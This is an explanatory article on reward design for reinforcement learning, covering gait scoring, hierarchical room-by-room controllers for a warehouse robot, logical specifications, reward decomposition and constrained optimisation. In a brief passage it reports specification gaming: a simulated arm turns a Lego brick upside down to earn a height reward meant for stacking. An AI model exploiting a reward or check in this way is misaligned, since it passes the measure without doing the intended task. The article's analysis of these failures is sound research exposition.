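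However, the product would be hard to use as a training reward. An untrained robot that falls immediately scores 0 on the first part, so improvements in the other three wouldn't change its overall score. Sadikoglu and colleagues use the product only to evaluate finished policies, and train on separate rewards written by a language model.

Their results also show that it is hard for a machine to judge a gait from video. A model that watched videos of the simulated robots gave one trotting policy 4.67 out of 5 and another 4.61. On the product of the four parts, the first scored 86.8% and the second 9.8%. A score of 9.8% could come from a single part near zero or from four mediocre parts of about 56% each. In either case, the video ratings missed a fault that was clear from the robot's recorded speeds and contacts.

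The opposite happened with a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to walk sideways like a crab. The video model gave the policy with the most accurate foot contacts (65%) only 2.72 out of 5, but gave a policy with 48% accuracy 4.44. Foot contacts evidently don't capture everything that makes a walk look like a crab's. The team also tried a trotting policy on a physical Go2, where dragging a leg would wear it down.

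### A brick turned upside down

Robots that handle objects add a further problem because the reward has to describe the object's state as well as the robot's movements. In a well-known example from 2017, Popov and colleagues trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. Part of the reward depended on the height of the first brick's bottom face, which stacking raises by the height of one brick. The arm instead turned the brick upside down on the table, which raised the bottom face by the same amount.

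The measurement was accurate, and the bottom face is at that height in every successful stack. The designers' only mistake was overlooking another arrangement that gives the same height. A term that compares the positions of the two bricks would distinguish the arrangements, but it might well have its own loophole, such as rewarding a robot that holds the brick in place and never releases it.

Checking the final position can work for a stacking reward, but it isn't enough when the way the robot gets there matters. In the package task that Lee and colleagues gave their simulated humanoid, the benchmark's hand-written reward got the robot to the box but didn't produce the gentle push it was instructed to make. The hand-written rewards largely failed across the researchers' four tasks of this kind, which also included opening a door and making a basketball shot. These failures happened in simulation,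 without the added difficulty of a real floor, real motors or a fragile package.

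## How does writing a separate reward for each part of a system work?

A reward for a whole task has to account for everything a robot might do between start and finish. In Delgrange and colleagues' version of the warehouse, an engineer writes a reward only for leaving one room by one door without hitting anything. The overall task, such as reaching the loading bay, is a logical formula about the floor plan, and a program uses it to calculate which door the robot should take in each room.

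### Rooms, doors and bad states

The method needs a map drawn as a graph, with a point for each room and a line for each door between rooms. Each room has its own Markov decision process, whose states record where the robot, the forklifts and the workers are. The engineer needs a simulator in which the robot can practise, but doesn't have to know the transition probabilities inside a room.

Delgrange and colleagues argue that this matches what engineers usually know. An engineer can easily draw a warehouse's floor plan but can't write down how every worker might react to a passing robot. Their other examples include computer networks, where engineers often know which routers are connected but can't easily model each routing decision, and robots whose skills depend on one another, such as grabbing a key and opening a door.

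For each room and each exit, reinforcement learning trains a policy to leave by that exit without passing through any bad state, such as contact with a worker, which researchers call a reach-avoid task. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) defines the local reward for a simple grid world as +r for reaching the right exit and −r for entering a bad state, where r can be any positive number. It adds potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues proved harmless, so that the robot also earns reward for getting closer to the exit.

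The second test environment, the video game Doom, needed a longer reward. It includes every change in the player's health, a bonus for a shot that hits an enemy, and an equal penalty for a shot that misses. Someone still had to decide how to weigh a missed shot against lost health, but only within a single room.

A reach-avoid task has no weights, but it still contains a trade-off. Its score is essentially the probability of reaching the exit safely, so a run that ends in a collision scores 0, as does one in which the robot waits in a corner until time runs out. A policy that reaches the exit 55% of the time and hits somebody the other 45% therefore scores higher than one that reaches it 50% of the time and otherwise waits. In the crash test that Knox and colleagues applied to driving rewards, the break-even crash probability would be 1, meaning that any chance of success would justify any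 risk of collision. An engineer who rejects that trade-off has to limit collisions separately.

### From a formula to a planner

When the robot enters a room, the planner picks an exit, and the policy for that exit takes over until the robot leaves. Delgrange and colleagues obtain the planner by reactive synthesis, which they trace to a 1989 paper by Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner. A synthesis program takes a model of the environment and a formula describing the task, and constructs a policy that satisfies the formula. If the environment involves chance, the program looks for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. "Reactive" means the policy has to keep responding to surroundings it doesn't control.

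The formula for the warehouse is ◇T, which in temporal logic means that the robot eventually visits a room in the set T. The formula has nothing to tune. If the model is right, the policy comes with a guarantee, which a trained neural network usually lacks.

However, synthesis needs a complete model, and the calculation grows with the number of states. The smallest grid world in the experiments has nine rooms of 20 × 20 cells, with 11 moving enemies. Ignoring walls, there are more than 10⁴² ways to place the robot and the enemies, so no program could go through them all.

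Delgrange and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning for the rooms, which are complicated and have unknown dynamics, and synthesis for the map, which is small and known. They call this a "separation of concerns". If the owner wants the robot to go to the packing area instead of the loading bay, the program recalculates the planner, and the room policies and their rewards stay as they are. With one reward for the whole building, an engineer would probably have to change the reward and train again.

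Temporal logic can also express longer instructions, such as visiting a charging station before the loading bay, but the theorems and experiments here cover only the simplest case, reaching one of a set of rooms. Delgrange and colleagues regard this case as a building block because checking a richer formula typically reduces to questions about reaching certain states.

The division also makes sparse rewards much less of a problem. Suppose an untrained robot, moving at random, finds the right door of a room in one attempt out of 20. If the goal is five rooms away, random movement gets there about once in 20⁵, or 3.2 million, attempts. A robot that practises one room at a time succeeds about once in 20 attempts from the start, and the planner calculates the whole route, so the robot doesn't have to find it by chance. Some of the problem remains, so the local rewards still include shaping, but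 finding a door needs far less guidance than finding a way through a building.

### Multiplying the rooms

Once the room policies exist, the planner needs one number for each combination of entrance and exit. This number, p(d, e), is the value the robot achieves when it enters through door d and tries to leave by door e. Delgrange and colleagues build a small Markov decision process from these numbers. Its states are the doors the robot may just have come through, plus one state for failure, and its actions are the exits. Choosing exit e takes the robot into the next room with probability p(d, e), and to the failure state otherwise.

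Nine rooms in a three-by-three square have at most 12 connecting doors. Each door can lead in two directions, so the small process has about 25 states, however large the rooms are. A program works backwards from the target to find the best achievable value W for each door:

W(d) = the largest p(d, e) × W(e) over all exits e,

with W = 1 for any door into the target room.

Suppose the robot can reach the loading bay through two rooms, crossing each safely 80% of the time, or through three rooms, crossing each safely 90% of the time. The short route succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the long one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the planner chooses the long route without anyone having to set a penalty for the extra room.

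In the actual method, p(d, e) is a discounted value, not a plain probability. A safe exit after n steps counts as γⁿ. If the robot crosses each of two rooms in three steps, the values multiply to γ³ × γ³ = γ⁶, which is the discounted value of the whole six-step run. Delgrange and colleagues prove that, in general, the small process gives exactly the same value as the full building if the room values are correct.

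Discounting can reverse the planner's choice, however. Suppose each room takes 20 steps to cross and γ is 0.99, as in the experiments. The two routes then have the values

long: 0.729 × 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.399

short: 0.64 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.428

so the planner takes the route that fails 36% of the time instead of 27%. It chooses the safer route only if γ is above about 0.9935. Splitting the reward therefore hasn't removed the problem that discounting caused for the slow and fast routes under a single reward.

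The planner also has to keep track of which door the robot used to enter the room. Suppose the policy for the east exit works well from the south door, but from the west door it leads straight past a busy forklift. A robot from the south should leave by the east exit, while a robot from the west should perhaps leave by the north exit and go around. A planner that tracked only the current room would have to give both robots the same instruction. Delgrange and colleagues prove that tracking the last door is enough, assuming that the starting situation in a room depends only on the entrance.

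### A smaller model of each room

The remaining difficulty is finding the room values, because a neural network policy is hard to analyse and the room's transition probabilities are unknown. Delgrange and colleagues have the learner build a simplified copy of each room, called a latent model, and calculate the values there.

One part of the network assigns each state of the real room to one of a limited number of abstract states. Delgrange and colleagues used 8,192 in the grid world and 16,384 in Doom. Another part predicts how the abstract states follow one another. Training alternates between improving these predictions and improving the policy. They train the policy with the deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

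The policy takes only the abstract state as input, so it can run in both the real room and the simplified one. Its value in the simplified room predicts its value in the real one. Earlier methods trained a policy and then made a smaller copy of it, and this procedure avoids that extra step.

A prediction is only as good as the model, so Delgrange and colleagues define a transition loss to measure the model's errors. Suppose that, when the robot moves east from a certain state, it really ends up in abstract state A 80% of the time and in B 20% of the time, while the model predicts 70% and 30%. The distance between the two distributions is half the sum of the differences:

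½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

The transition loss L is the average of this distance over the states and actions that occur when the policy runs. It is 0 for a perfect model and at most 1.

Nobody can calculate L directly without knowing the real probabilities. Delgrange and colleagues instead run the policy in the simulator, record the probability that the model gave to whatever happened next, and subtract the average from 1. The result is "probably approximately correct": with probability at least 1 − δ, the true loss is no more than the estimate plus ε. The number of simulated steps this requires is

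ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the values in the experiments, that is about 15,000 steps.

The estimate tends to be too high because it counts the room's own randomness as error. In the example above, the model assigns the actual outcome an average probability of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, so the estimated loss is 0.38, although the true loss is 0.1. A perfect model, with the correct 80% and 20%, would still have an estimated loss of 0.32.

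The loss then limits how far the predicted value can be from the real one. If V is the real value from the start of a run, V′ is the prediction, and T is the average length of a run in steps, then

|V − V′| ≤ L × T / (1 − γ).

Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for how a wrong prediction at one step can spoil every later step. The factor T appears because L averages over the whole run and the start is only one of T steps, so the error there could be T times the average.

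A further theorem by Delgrange and colleagues extends the bound from single rooms to the whole building. The robot practises from different starting situations than the ones it will meet under the planner. If practice covers all the situations that can arise, small losses in the separate rooms still lead to a small error for the composed controller, up to a constant factor K. An engineer can therefore train a controller for each room independently, and in parallel, before anyone has decided on the overall task.

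### Nine rooms, 49 rooms and Doom

In the grid world, the robot starts in one corner of the building and has to reach a goal in the opposite corner. Enemies move between rooms. Some patrol along the walls, some chase the robot and some wander at random. The robot loses a life if it touches an enemy or runs out of time. Occasional power-ups make it briefly invincible.

Because the rooms resemble one another, Delgrange and colleagues trained four policies, one for each compass direction, instead of the 36 required for nine rooms with four exits each. To learn where enemies tend to be when the robot enters a room, they let it move through the building using randomly chosen exits. They reused the four policies in buildings with 25 and 49 rooms without retraining them.

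The comparison was a standard DQN learner trained on the whole nine-room building with distance-based shaping. It had three lives, compared with one for the room policies, and five times as long to finish. It learned to touch enemies less often but struggled to reach the goal.

This comparison favours the composed method in one respect, because its planner uses the map. The baseline's shaping reward used the grid distance to the goal and ignored walls, so it could lead the robot into a dead end. Shaping based on the number of rooms still to cross would have given the baseline some of the map's information.

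Doom is harder to perceive. The agent receives a 60 × 45 pixel image, along with its own speed, direction and health. The map has eight rooms, and new enemies keep appearing.

The table gives the share of runs in which the composed controller reached the goal. The last two columns give the controller's discounted value at γ = 0.99, as the latent model predicted it and as the researchers observed it.

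| Environment | Enemies | Lives | Runs that succeeded | Predicted value | Observed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 9 rooms | 11 | 1 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid world, 9 rooms | 11 | 3 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid world, 25 rooms | 23 | 3 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.0078 |
| Grid world, 25 rooms | 23 | 5 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.0083 |
| Grid world, 49 rooms | 47 | 7 | 3% | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 |
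| Doom, 8 rooms | 8 | – | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 14 | – | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom, 8 rooms | 20 | – | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

In the nine-room building, the composed controller reached the goal in more than half the runs, on a task the standard learner could hardly do. The policies also worked in a 25-room building they had not been trained on, though the robot had more lives there. A controller that fails in three runs out of ten is far from ready for a warehouse with people in it. Delgrange and colleagues present the experiments as illustrations of a mainly theoretical contribution.

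The success rate for 49 rooms is lower than expected from multiplying the per-room success rate. If the robot crosses a three-by-three building from corner to corner, it has to get through at least four rooms before the last one, so a 55% success rate implies about 86% per room. In a seven-by-seven building it would have to get through at least 12, and 0.86¹² is about 16%. The observed rate was only 3%, which fits four successes in 150 runs, even though the robot had seven lives and there were slightly fewer enemies per room. It may have failed partly because it ran out of time, or because it met situations that its training in single rooms didn't cover.

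### Predicted and observed values

A planner uses predicted values to choose between routes, so the accuracy of those values matters. In Doom, all three predictions were within 0.02 of the observed value, which is about as much as the results varied between batches of runs.

In the grid world, the predicted value ranged from nearly twice to 760 times the observed value. When the robot had three lives instead of one in the nine-room building, the predicted value tripled while the observed value fell to about a seventh. This may be partly because the room policies were trained with a single life.

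The model seems to have erred mainly by underestimating how long runs take. If every successful run took n steps, the observed value would be the success rate multiplied by 0.99ⁿ. For the robot with three lives, 0.70 × 0.99ⁿ = 0.010 gives an n of about 420. The prediction of 0.434 would require the robot to arrive within about 83 steps even if it never failed. A planner could still pick good exits if the model were equally optimistic about every route, and the success rates suggest that its choices were reasonable. But the predicted value would have badly misled an engineer who relied on it.

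Delgrange and colleagues describe the predicted values as close to the observed ones, which is true for Doom but not for most of the grid-world results. A workshop version, *Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024), makes the more specific claim that the grid-world predictions are consistent with the observations because they fall between the observed discounted value and the success rate. For the robot with three lives, that range runs from 0.010 to 0.70, so almost any prediction would have counted as consistent.

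The estimated losses are generally lower in Doom (0.32 to 0.48 for the four directions) than in the grid world (0.48 to 0.78). Delgrange and colleagues infer from this that the Doom model is more accurate, and note that its better predictions support the theory. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but because the estimate also counts randomness as error, lower losses could just mean that events in Doom are more predictable from one step to the next. The perfect model in the 80–20 example would score 0.32, the same as the best policy in Doom.

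### What the guarantee amounts to

Delgrange and colleagues name formal guarantees as the main advantage of their framework, so it is worth putting the reported losses into the bound. At γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies everything by 100. With the lowest loss, 0.320, the bound becomes

|V − V′| ≤ 0.320 × T × 100 = 32T.

Both values lie between 0 and 1, so they can't differ by more than 1. The bound is at least 32 even for a one-step run, so it gives no information. For a 20-step run, the bound is 640 for the best policy in Doom and about 1,560 for the worst one in the grid world. Another version of the bound, which averages over all the states a policy visits, doesn't include the factor T, but it is still about 32 at best.

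A smaller discount factor γ wouldn't make the bound useful, because the bound is always at least L × T, which is above 1 for any run of four steps or more, even at the lowest loss. A larger γ loosens the bound further. At 0.9935, where the planner in the warehouse example starts to prefer the safer route, the multiplier is already about 154. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the discount factors that come closest to measuring safe arrival.

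To show that a prediction for 20-step runs is within 0.1 of the truth, the loss would have to be at most

0.1 × 0.01 / 20 = 0.00005.

The model would then have to assign an average probability of 99.995% to what actually happens next. No model can do that in a room where a worker might turn left or right at random, because the estimate counts this randomness as error. Measuring a loss to that precision would also take about 600 million simulated steps instead of 15,000.

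The bound for the whole building has the same divisor, and the constant K makes the bound larger still. Delgrange and colleagues' formula for K compares how often the robot starts from each situation in training and in use, takes the largest ratio between the two frequencies, and raises it to the power of the number of states. If one starting situation is 1% more common in use than in training, and there are only 1,000 states, this factor is about 21,000. The true effect may be far smaller, but the theorem allows for an error of that size.

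Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge in the workshop version that the bounds are "currently quite conservative" and list tighter ones as future work. That description is mild, since a bound of 640 on a number that can't exceed 1 doesn't help an engineer decide whether to use a controller. A bound of 0.2 on an error of 0.01 would also be conservative, but it could still help with that decision.

The theorems are still useful because they prove that the predicted values approach the real ones as the losses shrink to zero, which is a reason to train the model to reduce its loss. The results about multiplying room values and remembering the last door don't depend on the loss. The accurate predictions in Doom are also evidence, but that evidence comes from running the controller and comparing the results, not from the bound, which would have allowed completely wrong predictions.

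An engineer could get a usable guarantee for a room more simply by running its policy many times in the simulator and counting the safe exits. About 18,000 runs are enough to estimate a success rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however complicated the room is. The planner could multiply these rates as it does the model's predictions. If the three rooms of the detour each have a measured rate of 0.90, and all three measurements are within a point of the truth, the route's success probability is between 0.705 and 0.754. Estimating the rate for a new starting situation would take more runs, which the latent model doesn't need. Like the published bounds, the measured rates hold only for the simulator and the starting situations tested.

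## When does splitting the reward fail, and what other ways of splitting are there?

Delgrange and colleagues' planner treats a trip through the warehouse as a chain of rooms and multiplies the rooms' values. The product is accurate for the whole trip only if the rooms are separate problems, which depends on four conditions.

### When the parts add up to the whole

To split the reward, someone has to know where each part of the task begins and ends. Suppose an engineer trains one policy to reach the loading area, without realising that one corner is a ramp too steep for the robot to climb back up. The policy can stop on the ramp and still collect its full reward, leaving the robot stuck when the next policy takes over.

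Splitting the reward can fail when what the robot does in one part of a task makes the next part harder. Suppose it can cross room A quickly, with a 95% chance of getting out safely and 40% of its battery left, or slowly, with a 90% chance and 70% left. In room B it succeeds 90% of the time if it enters with at least half its charge, and 20% of the time otherwise. A reward for leaving room A safely favours the quick crossing, which gives a 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% chance of success across both rooms, whereas the slow crossing would give 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) describes a dilemma here: ignoring the value of the state in which a part ends risks poor behaviour overall, but including it can require a large representation, because that value depends on all the rewards still to come.

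Each policy also has to practise from the states in which the previous policy leaves the robot. Suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time from the left half of a doorway and 40% of the time from the right half. If it practises equally from both, its measured success rate is 67.5%. But if the previous policy always leaves the robot in the right half, the true rate is 40%.

The last condition is that no requirement covers the whole trip. Suppose the owner allows a 1% chance of collision over five rooms, and an engineer divides it equally, giving each room a limit of 0.2%. The chance could be kept to 0.1% in each of four quiet rooms and 0.5% in a busy one. The total of 0.9% would satisfy the owner, but the busy room would exceed its limit. For a total such as energy, the engineer can add the remaining amount to the state, as Libin and colleagues did with weeks of school closure. The planner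 then has to track the charge at every door.

### Which applications divide well?

No study has checked these conditions for epidemics, plasmas, balloons and robots, so the following is an inference from how each system works.

Splitting the reward probably works best for robots that handle objects or move between rooms. Reaching for an object, gripping it and putting it down are separate stages that a program can check, though a bad grip can spoil the next stage. The reward for walking doesn't divide by leg, because a trot depends on how the legs move together.

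A plasma run can be split into phases. On TCV, conventional controllers create the plasma before the learned one takes over. A further split might have helped on EAST, where Adishchev and colleagues added a bonus for every step after the plasma became diverted. One policy could have made the transition and another could have held the new shape, without a bonus competing against the shape terms. But the transition policy might then hand over a badly stretched plasma, or coils close to their current limits, unless its target excluded those states. Giving each coil its own reward within a phase would make little sense, because all the coils act on the same plasma.

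A balloon flight divides into days and nights, but battery charge carries over from one to the next. A policy rewarded only for daytime hours in range is not rewarded for saving power for the night. Loon's reward was also so short that splitting it would have helped little.

Epidemics are the least suited to splitting the reward. Splitting by district is a problem because infections cross borders, which may be why Libin and colleagues' single learner for 11 districts did better than 11 separate ones. Splitting by time has a similar problem, because this month's restrictions affect how many people are infectious or still susceptible next month. A budget for closures also has to last for the whole epidemic.

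### Dividing something other than the floor plan

Other methods differ in what they divide and in what they guarantee.

| What the method divides | What each piece is | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| The required success rate | A part with its own minimum rate | The overall rate, if every part meets its minimum from every starting state |
| A logical instruction | One reach-avoid task | A lower bound on success, as reliable as the measurements behind it |
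| A logical instruction, with proofs | One reach-avoid task and a certificate | A proved lower bound, if the model of the system is right |
| A sum of rewards | One learner per term | The best overall policy, but only with some learning rules |
| The designer's work | One reward per training environment | Nothing formal |

### Handing down a required success rate

In ordinary engineering, designers divide a requirement on a whole system into requirements on its components. Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, do this for a robot that must cross a labyrinth successfully at least 95% of the time. Some rooms contain lava, which ends the run. Each of twelve subsystems covers one stretch of the labyrinth and has a set of allowed starting states, a set of states in which it counts as finished, and a time limit.

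No matter where a subsystem finishes, the same group of other subsystems must be able to take over. This rule would expose the battery problem, because if room B accepts only robots with at least half their charge, room A's target has to require that charge too, and the quick crossing counts as a failure. The designer still has to know that the charge matters.

The simplest local reward is 1 for finishing in time and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. Its expected total equals the probability of success, so the planner can't choose a riskier route just for being shorter, as Delgrange and colleagues' planner can. The designer may use any other reward, as long as the trained policy reaches its required success rate.

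An optimisation program finds the lowest subsystem success rates at which some route still achieves 95%. It first chose the shortest route, past the lava, which needed about 0.97 from each of two subsystems and nearly 1 from two others. The success rate in one lava room never rose above 0.88, because each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by another. Once that room had used up its training budget, the program switched to a route with five other subsystems and required 0.99 from each, which was just enough because 0.99⁵ is 0.951. The same approach could divide the 1% collision limit by giving the busy room a larger share.

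The whole process took fewer than two million training steps, while a single learner for the entire labyrinth needed about thirty million. Neary and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair, because only their method had the start and finish states in advance.

If every subsystem reaches its required success rate from every permitted starting state, the whole system provably succeeds at least as often as the plan predicts. The experiments don't fully check this condition, because they estimate each rate from 300 runs with randomly chosen starting states. This gives an average, while the proof assumes that the rate holds even from the worst starting state. The estimates can also be too high by chance. A subsystem with a true rate of 0.98 will score 0.99 or better in 300 runs about one time in seven, and five such subsystems in a row would succeed only about 90% of the time.

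In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, an extended version of an earlier paper, Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) reused trained subsystems in a new environment. Without training or testing in that environment, their program correctly predicted that the combined subsystems would meet their requirement. They also point out that a robot with limited sensors needs some way to tell when a part of the task has ended, and they assume that it has one.

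### Following a logical instruction

In *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) start from an instruction written in SpectRL, a small formal language. A SpectRL instruction can tell a robot to achieve a condition, achieve it while keeping another condition true, do one thing after another, or do either of two things. Their program, DiRL, turns the instruction into a graph whose points are sets of states, such as "in the top-left room". Each line between points is a reach-avoid task.

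For a robot arm, moving a block becomes four steps: get near the block, hold it, lift it, and bring it to the goal. The engineer does not weight the steps against each other, but has to define each condition in terms of measurements. If Popov and colleagues had defined "stacked" by the height of the brick's bottom face, their arm could still have met the condition by turning the brick upside down.

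DiRL gives each line a weight of −log p, where p is the measured success rate, and searches for the route with the lowest total weight. Adding these weights is equivalent to multiplying the success rates, so a route with total weight c succeeds with probability at least e⁻ᶜ if the measurements are right. DiRL trains a policy only when the search needs it, starting from the states where the earlier policies actually leave the robot. In a building with 16 rooms, DiRL learned five instructions of increasing length, while none of the rival methods learned any beyond the second. The training DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph.

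Practising from the real arrival states makes the prediction more accurate but doesn't necessarily improve the plan. In the battery example, DiRL would measure the 20% success rate in room B after the quick crossing, but it would already have trained the policy for room A, and it trains each policy at most once. Similarly, Jothimurugan and colleagues call their search a heuristic because the cost of a line depends on how the robot arrives.

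*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of graph but requires a proof for every line. Along with each policy, its method, CLAPS, learns a function that assigns a number to every state. The number must be at most 1 at the start and at least λ in any unsafe state, and it must fall on average at every step until the robot reaches its target.

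The robot is like a gambler who starts with one coin and loses on average. The gambler has at most a 1-in-λ chance of ever holding λ coins, and for the same reason the robot has at most a 1-in-λ chance of reaching an unsafe state. Otherwise it reaches its target, because the number can't keep falling forever. With λ = 10, the policy is guaranteed to succeed at least 90% of the time. CLAPS raises this guarantee to 91.8% in one example by accounting for how many steps the robot would need to reach danger. The proof holds for every starting state in the region, so the robot can enter it anywhere.

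In a test with nine rooms and random disturbances, the researchers found no proof for the undivided task. They then divided it into three parts and proved success rates of at least 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which multiply to about 33%. This guarantee is more informative to an engineer than Delgrange and colleagues' bounds, but it is still compatible with the robot failing two times in three. The true success rate is probably much higher, since none of the plotted runs touched a wall. Proving 95% for the whole trip would require about 98.3% for each part. CLAPS also requires a mathematical model of how the system moves, which was simple here because the state was just the robot's two coordinates, but nobody has such a model for a warehouse full of workers.

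### Repairing a split that can't be learned

Sometimes one line of the graph is too hard, often because the engineer drew a region too broadly. In December 2025 a program called AutoSpec automated the repair. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, describe how it looks at where the trained policy succeeded and failed, and then tries four changes in turn:

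- Shrink the target to the part that successful runs reached, and mark the places where runs failed as unsafe.
- Add a waypoint, taken from the middle of successful runs.
- Restrict the starting region to states from which the policy succeeded.
- Look for a detour through other points in the graph.

Each change helped in a test designed for it. For example, when part of the target was a trap, shrinking the target raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. Adding a waypoint on a long route raised it from 20% to 90%. In randomly generated buildings with 100 rooms, adding AutoSpec to DiRL raised the success rate from about 20% to about 60% and increased computing time by roughly 60%.

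Restricting the starting region could also solve the battery problem, because AutoSpec could learn that the robot succeeds in room B only when it arrives with enough charge, and then require it to leave room A with that much. But the robot would have to arrive with enough charge in some runs, or AutoSpec would have nothing to learn from. Ambadkar and colleagues ran into the same limit when they combined AutoSpec with LSTS, a learning method that divides its training among all the lines at once. Several lines never had a successful run, so AutoSpec couldn't repair them.

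Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies AutoSpec's repaired instruction also satisfies the original. This is reassuring for safety because AutoSpec can't loosen a requirement to make learning easier. But it also can't detect a requirement that the engineer forgot.

### Adding up the values of several learners

Unlike rooms, which come one after another, many objectives apply all the time, such as limiting illness and limiting lockdown. If the reward is a sum, a designer can give each term its own learner. Each learner estimates how much of its own reward each action will bring, and an arbitrator picks the action with the highest total estimate. Russell and Zimdars proposed this in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003).

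They note that it has advantages over letting each learner only recommend an action. Suppose going left is worth 10 to one learner and 0 to the other, going right is worth 0 and 10, and going straight on is worth 8 to both. The first learner recommends left and the second recommends right, so neither recommends going straight on, although its total of 16 is the highest.

Adding the values can still miss the compromise if each learner's values are calculated as if it will choose every action from the next step on. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two goals, where reaching either one ends the run. If each goal is worth 1 to its own learner and nothing to the other, and γ is 0.9, going to either goal has a total value of 1. Waiting one step is worth 0.9 to each learner, because each calculation has the robot going to that learner's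 goal next. The total is 1.8, so the robot waits forever. A compromise worth 0.8 to each learner would total 1.6, so the robot would still wait.

The fault comes from ordinary Q-learning's rule, which values the next state by the learner's own best action there. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the action the robot actually takes. A robot that waits forever earns nothing, so Sarsa lowers its estimate of the value of waiting. Russell and Zimdars report that local Sarsa learners, unlike local Q-learners, reach the best overall policy. According to *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), a later method called RD² makes a similar correction by having every learner assume the next action will be the one with the highest total value across learners.

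Laroche and colleagues also propose learners that predict the arbitrator's choice. They prove that these learners reach the optimum if each sees the full state, but not if each sees only its own part. Showing every learner the full state removes much of what makes the separate problems easy.

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, accepted a policy that is generally not optimal in return for faster learning. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, they gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own learner. The program scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program. Its learners assumed that all future moves would be random. This prevents the endless waiting, but it makes them too cautious near danger, because a random move could lead straight into a ghost.

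The designers still had to set the relative weights. They first gave a ghost a weight of −1,000, against 10 for a pellet. The score rose to about 10,000 and then fell, because once only a few pellets were left, the learned penalty for ghosts outweighed their value and Ms. Pac-Man had trouble finishing levels. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the values of everything that scores points and changing the ghost weight to −10.

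### One reward for each training environment

Tuning one reward for many environments can require repeated revisions, because a change that fixes the robot's behaviour in one room may break it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each training environment. A program then infers a common reward from them, treating each as evidence, as in inverse reward design.

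Let ξ be the path that a separate reward produces in its own environment. A candidate for the common reward, with weights θ, gains support in proportion to

exp(βR(ξ; θ)) / Z(θ),

where R(ξ; θ) is the candidate's score for that path, β is how reliable the designer is, and Z(θ) corrects for candidates that give high scores to everything. The program multiplies the support from all the environments and plans with the average of the resulting rewards. Suppose a robot accepts a detour of 10 cm to stay clear of a vase in one room, and 40 cm to stay clear of a person's head in another. Together the two rooms suggest that the head matters about four times as much, although the designer never compared them.

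Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people who set weights for a grid world and 60 who set them for a simulated robot arm moving around a table, a vase and a person. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than tuning one reward for all of them, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. In new environments, the resulting rewards also had 69.8% less regret, the amount by which the robot's path falls short of the best possible one.

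Follow-up studies in the grid world found smaller gains overall, with 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. The method helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. When all five were present, the designer had to weigh everything at once anyway, and the advantage disappeared. The time saving was significant with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

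The participants were online workers who saw the desired path and had to find weights that reproduced it. The task tests how well people can turn a known behaviour into numbers, which is only part of a reward designer's job. The common reward is still a single reward, so it can't express a strict priority or a limit on risk any better than one written by hand. If a hazard appears in none of the training environments, the designer's rewards contain no evidence about how much it matters.

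## Can constraints, human judgement or language models take over from the hand-written reward?

Suppose a warehouse owner will accept a robot collision on one trip in 10,000. The owner can't put that figure directly into a reward, because the matching penalty depends on unknown collision rates. Splitting the reward by room or training environment doesn't change this. The owner can instead use the figure as a constraint and train the robot to stay within it.

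### Limits in place of weights

A constrained Markov decision process has a reward r and also one or more costs, each with its own limit. *Human-Centric Active Perception for Autonomous Observation* (2020) states the aim as finding the policy that maximises

the expected sum of r,

provided that, for every cost cₖ with limit dₖ,

the expected sum of cₖ ≤ dₖ.

In the warehouse, r could reward deliveries, c could be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and d would be 0.0001. Because d limits collisions directly, nobody has to decide how many deliveries would make up for one.

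The usual algorithm still uses that exchange rate, but it finds the rate during training. It trains the policy on the combined reward r − λc and then adjusts the multiplier λ:

λ ← λ + η × (average cost − d),

where η is a small step size and λ can't fall below zero. Too many collisions raise λ, so the next policy is more careful. When collisions are below the limit, λ falls, which lets the learner concentrate on the main reward, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) points out that once λ stops changing, it equals the trade-off between reward and cost that the designer was looking for.

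If the aisle route earns about 4.1 more than the detour and one in 1,000 trips through the aisle ends in a collision, λ settles near 4.1/0.001 = 4,100, where the two routes score the same. If collisions in the aisle are twice as likely, λ settles near 2,050. The engineer sets the limit to 0.0001 in both cases and doesn't need to know either multiplier.

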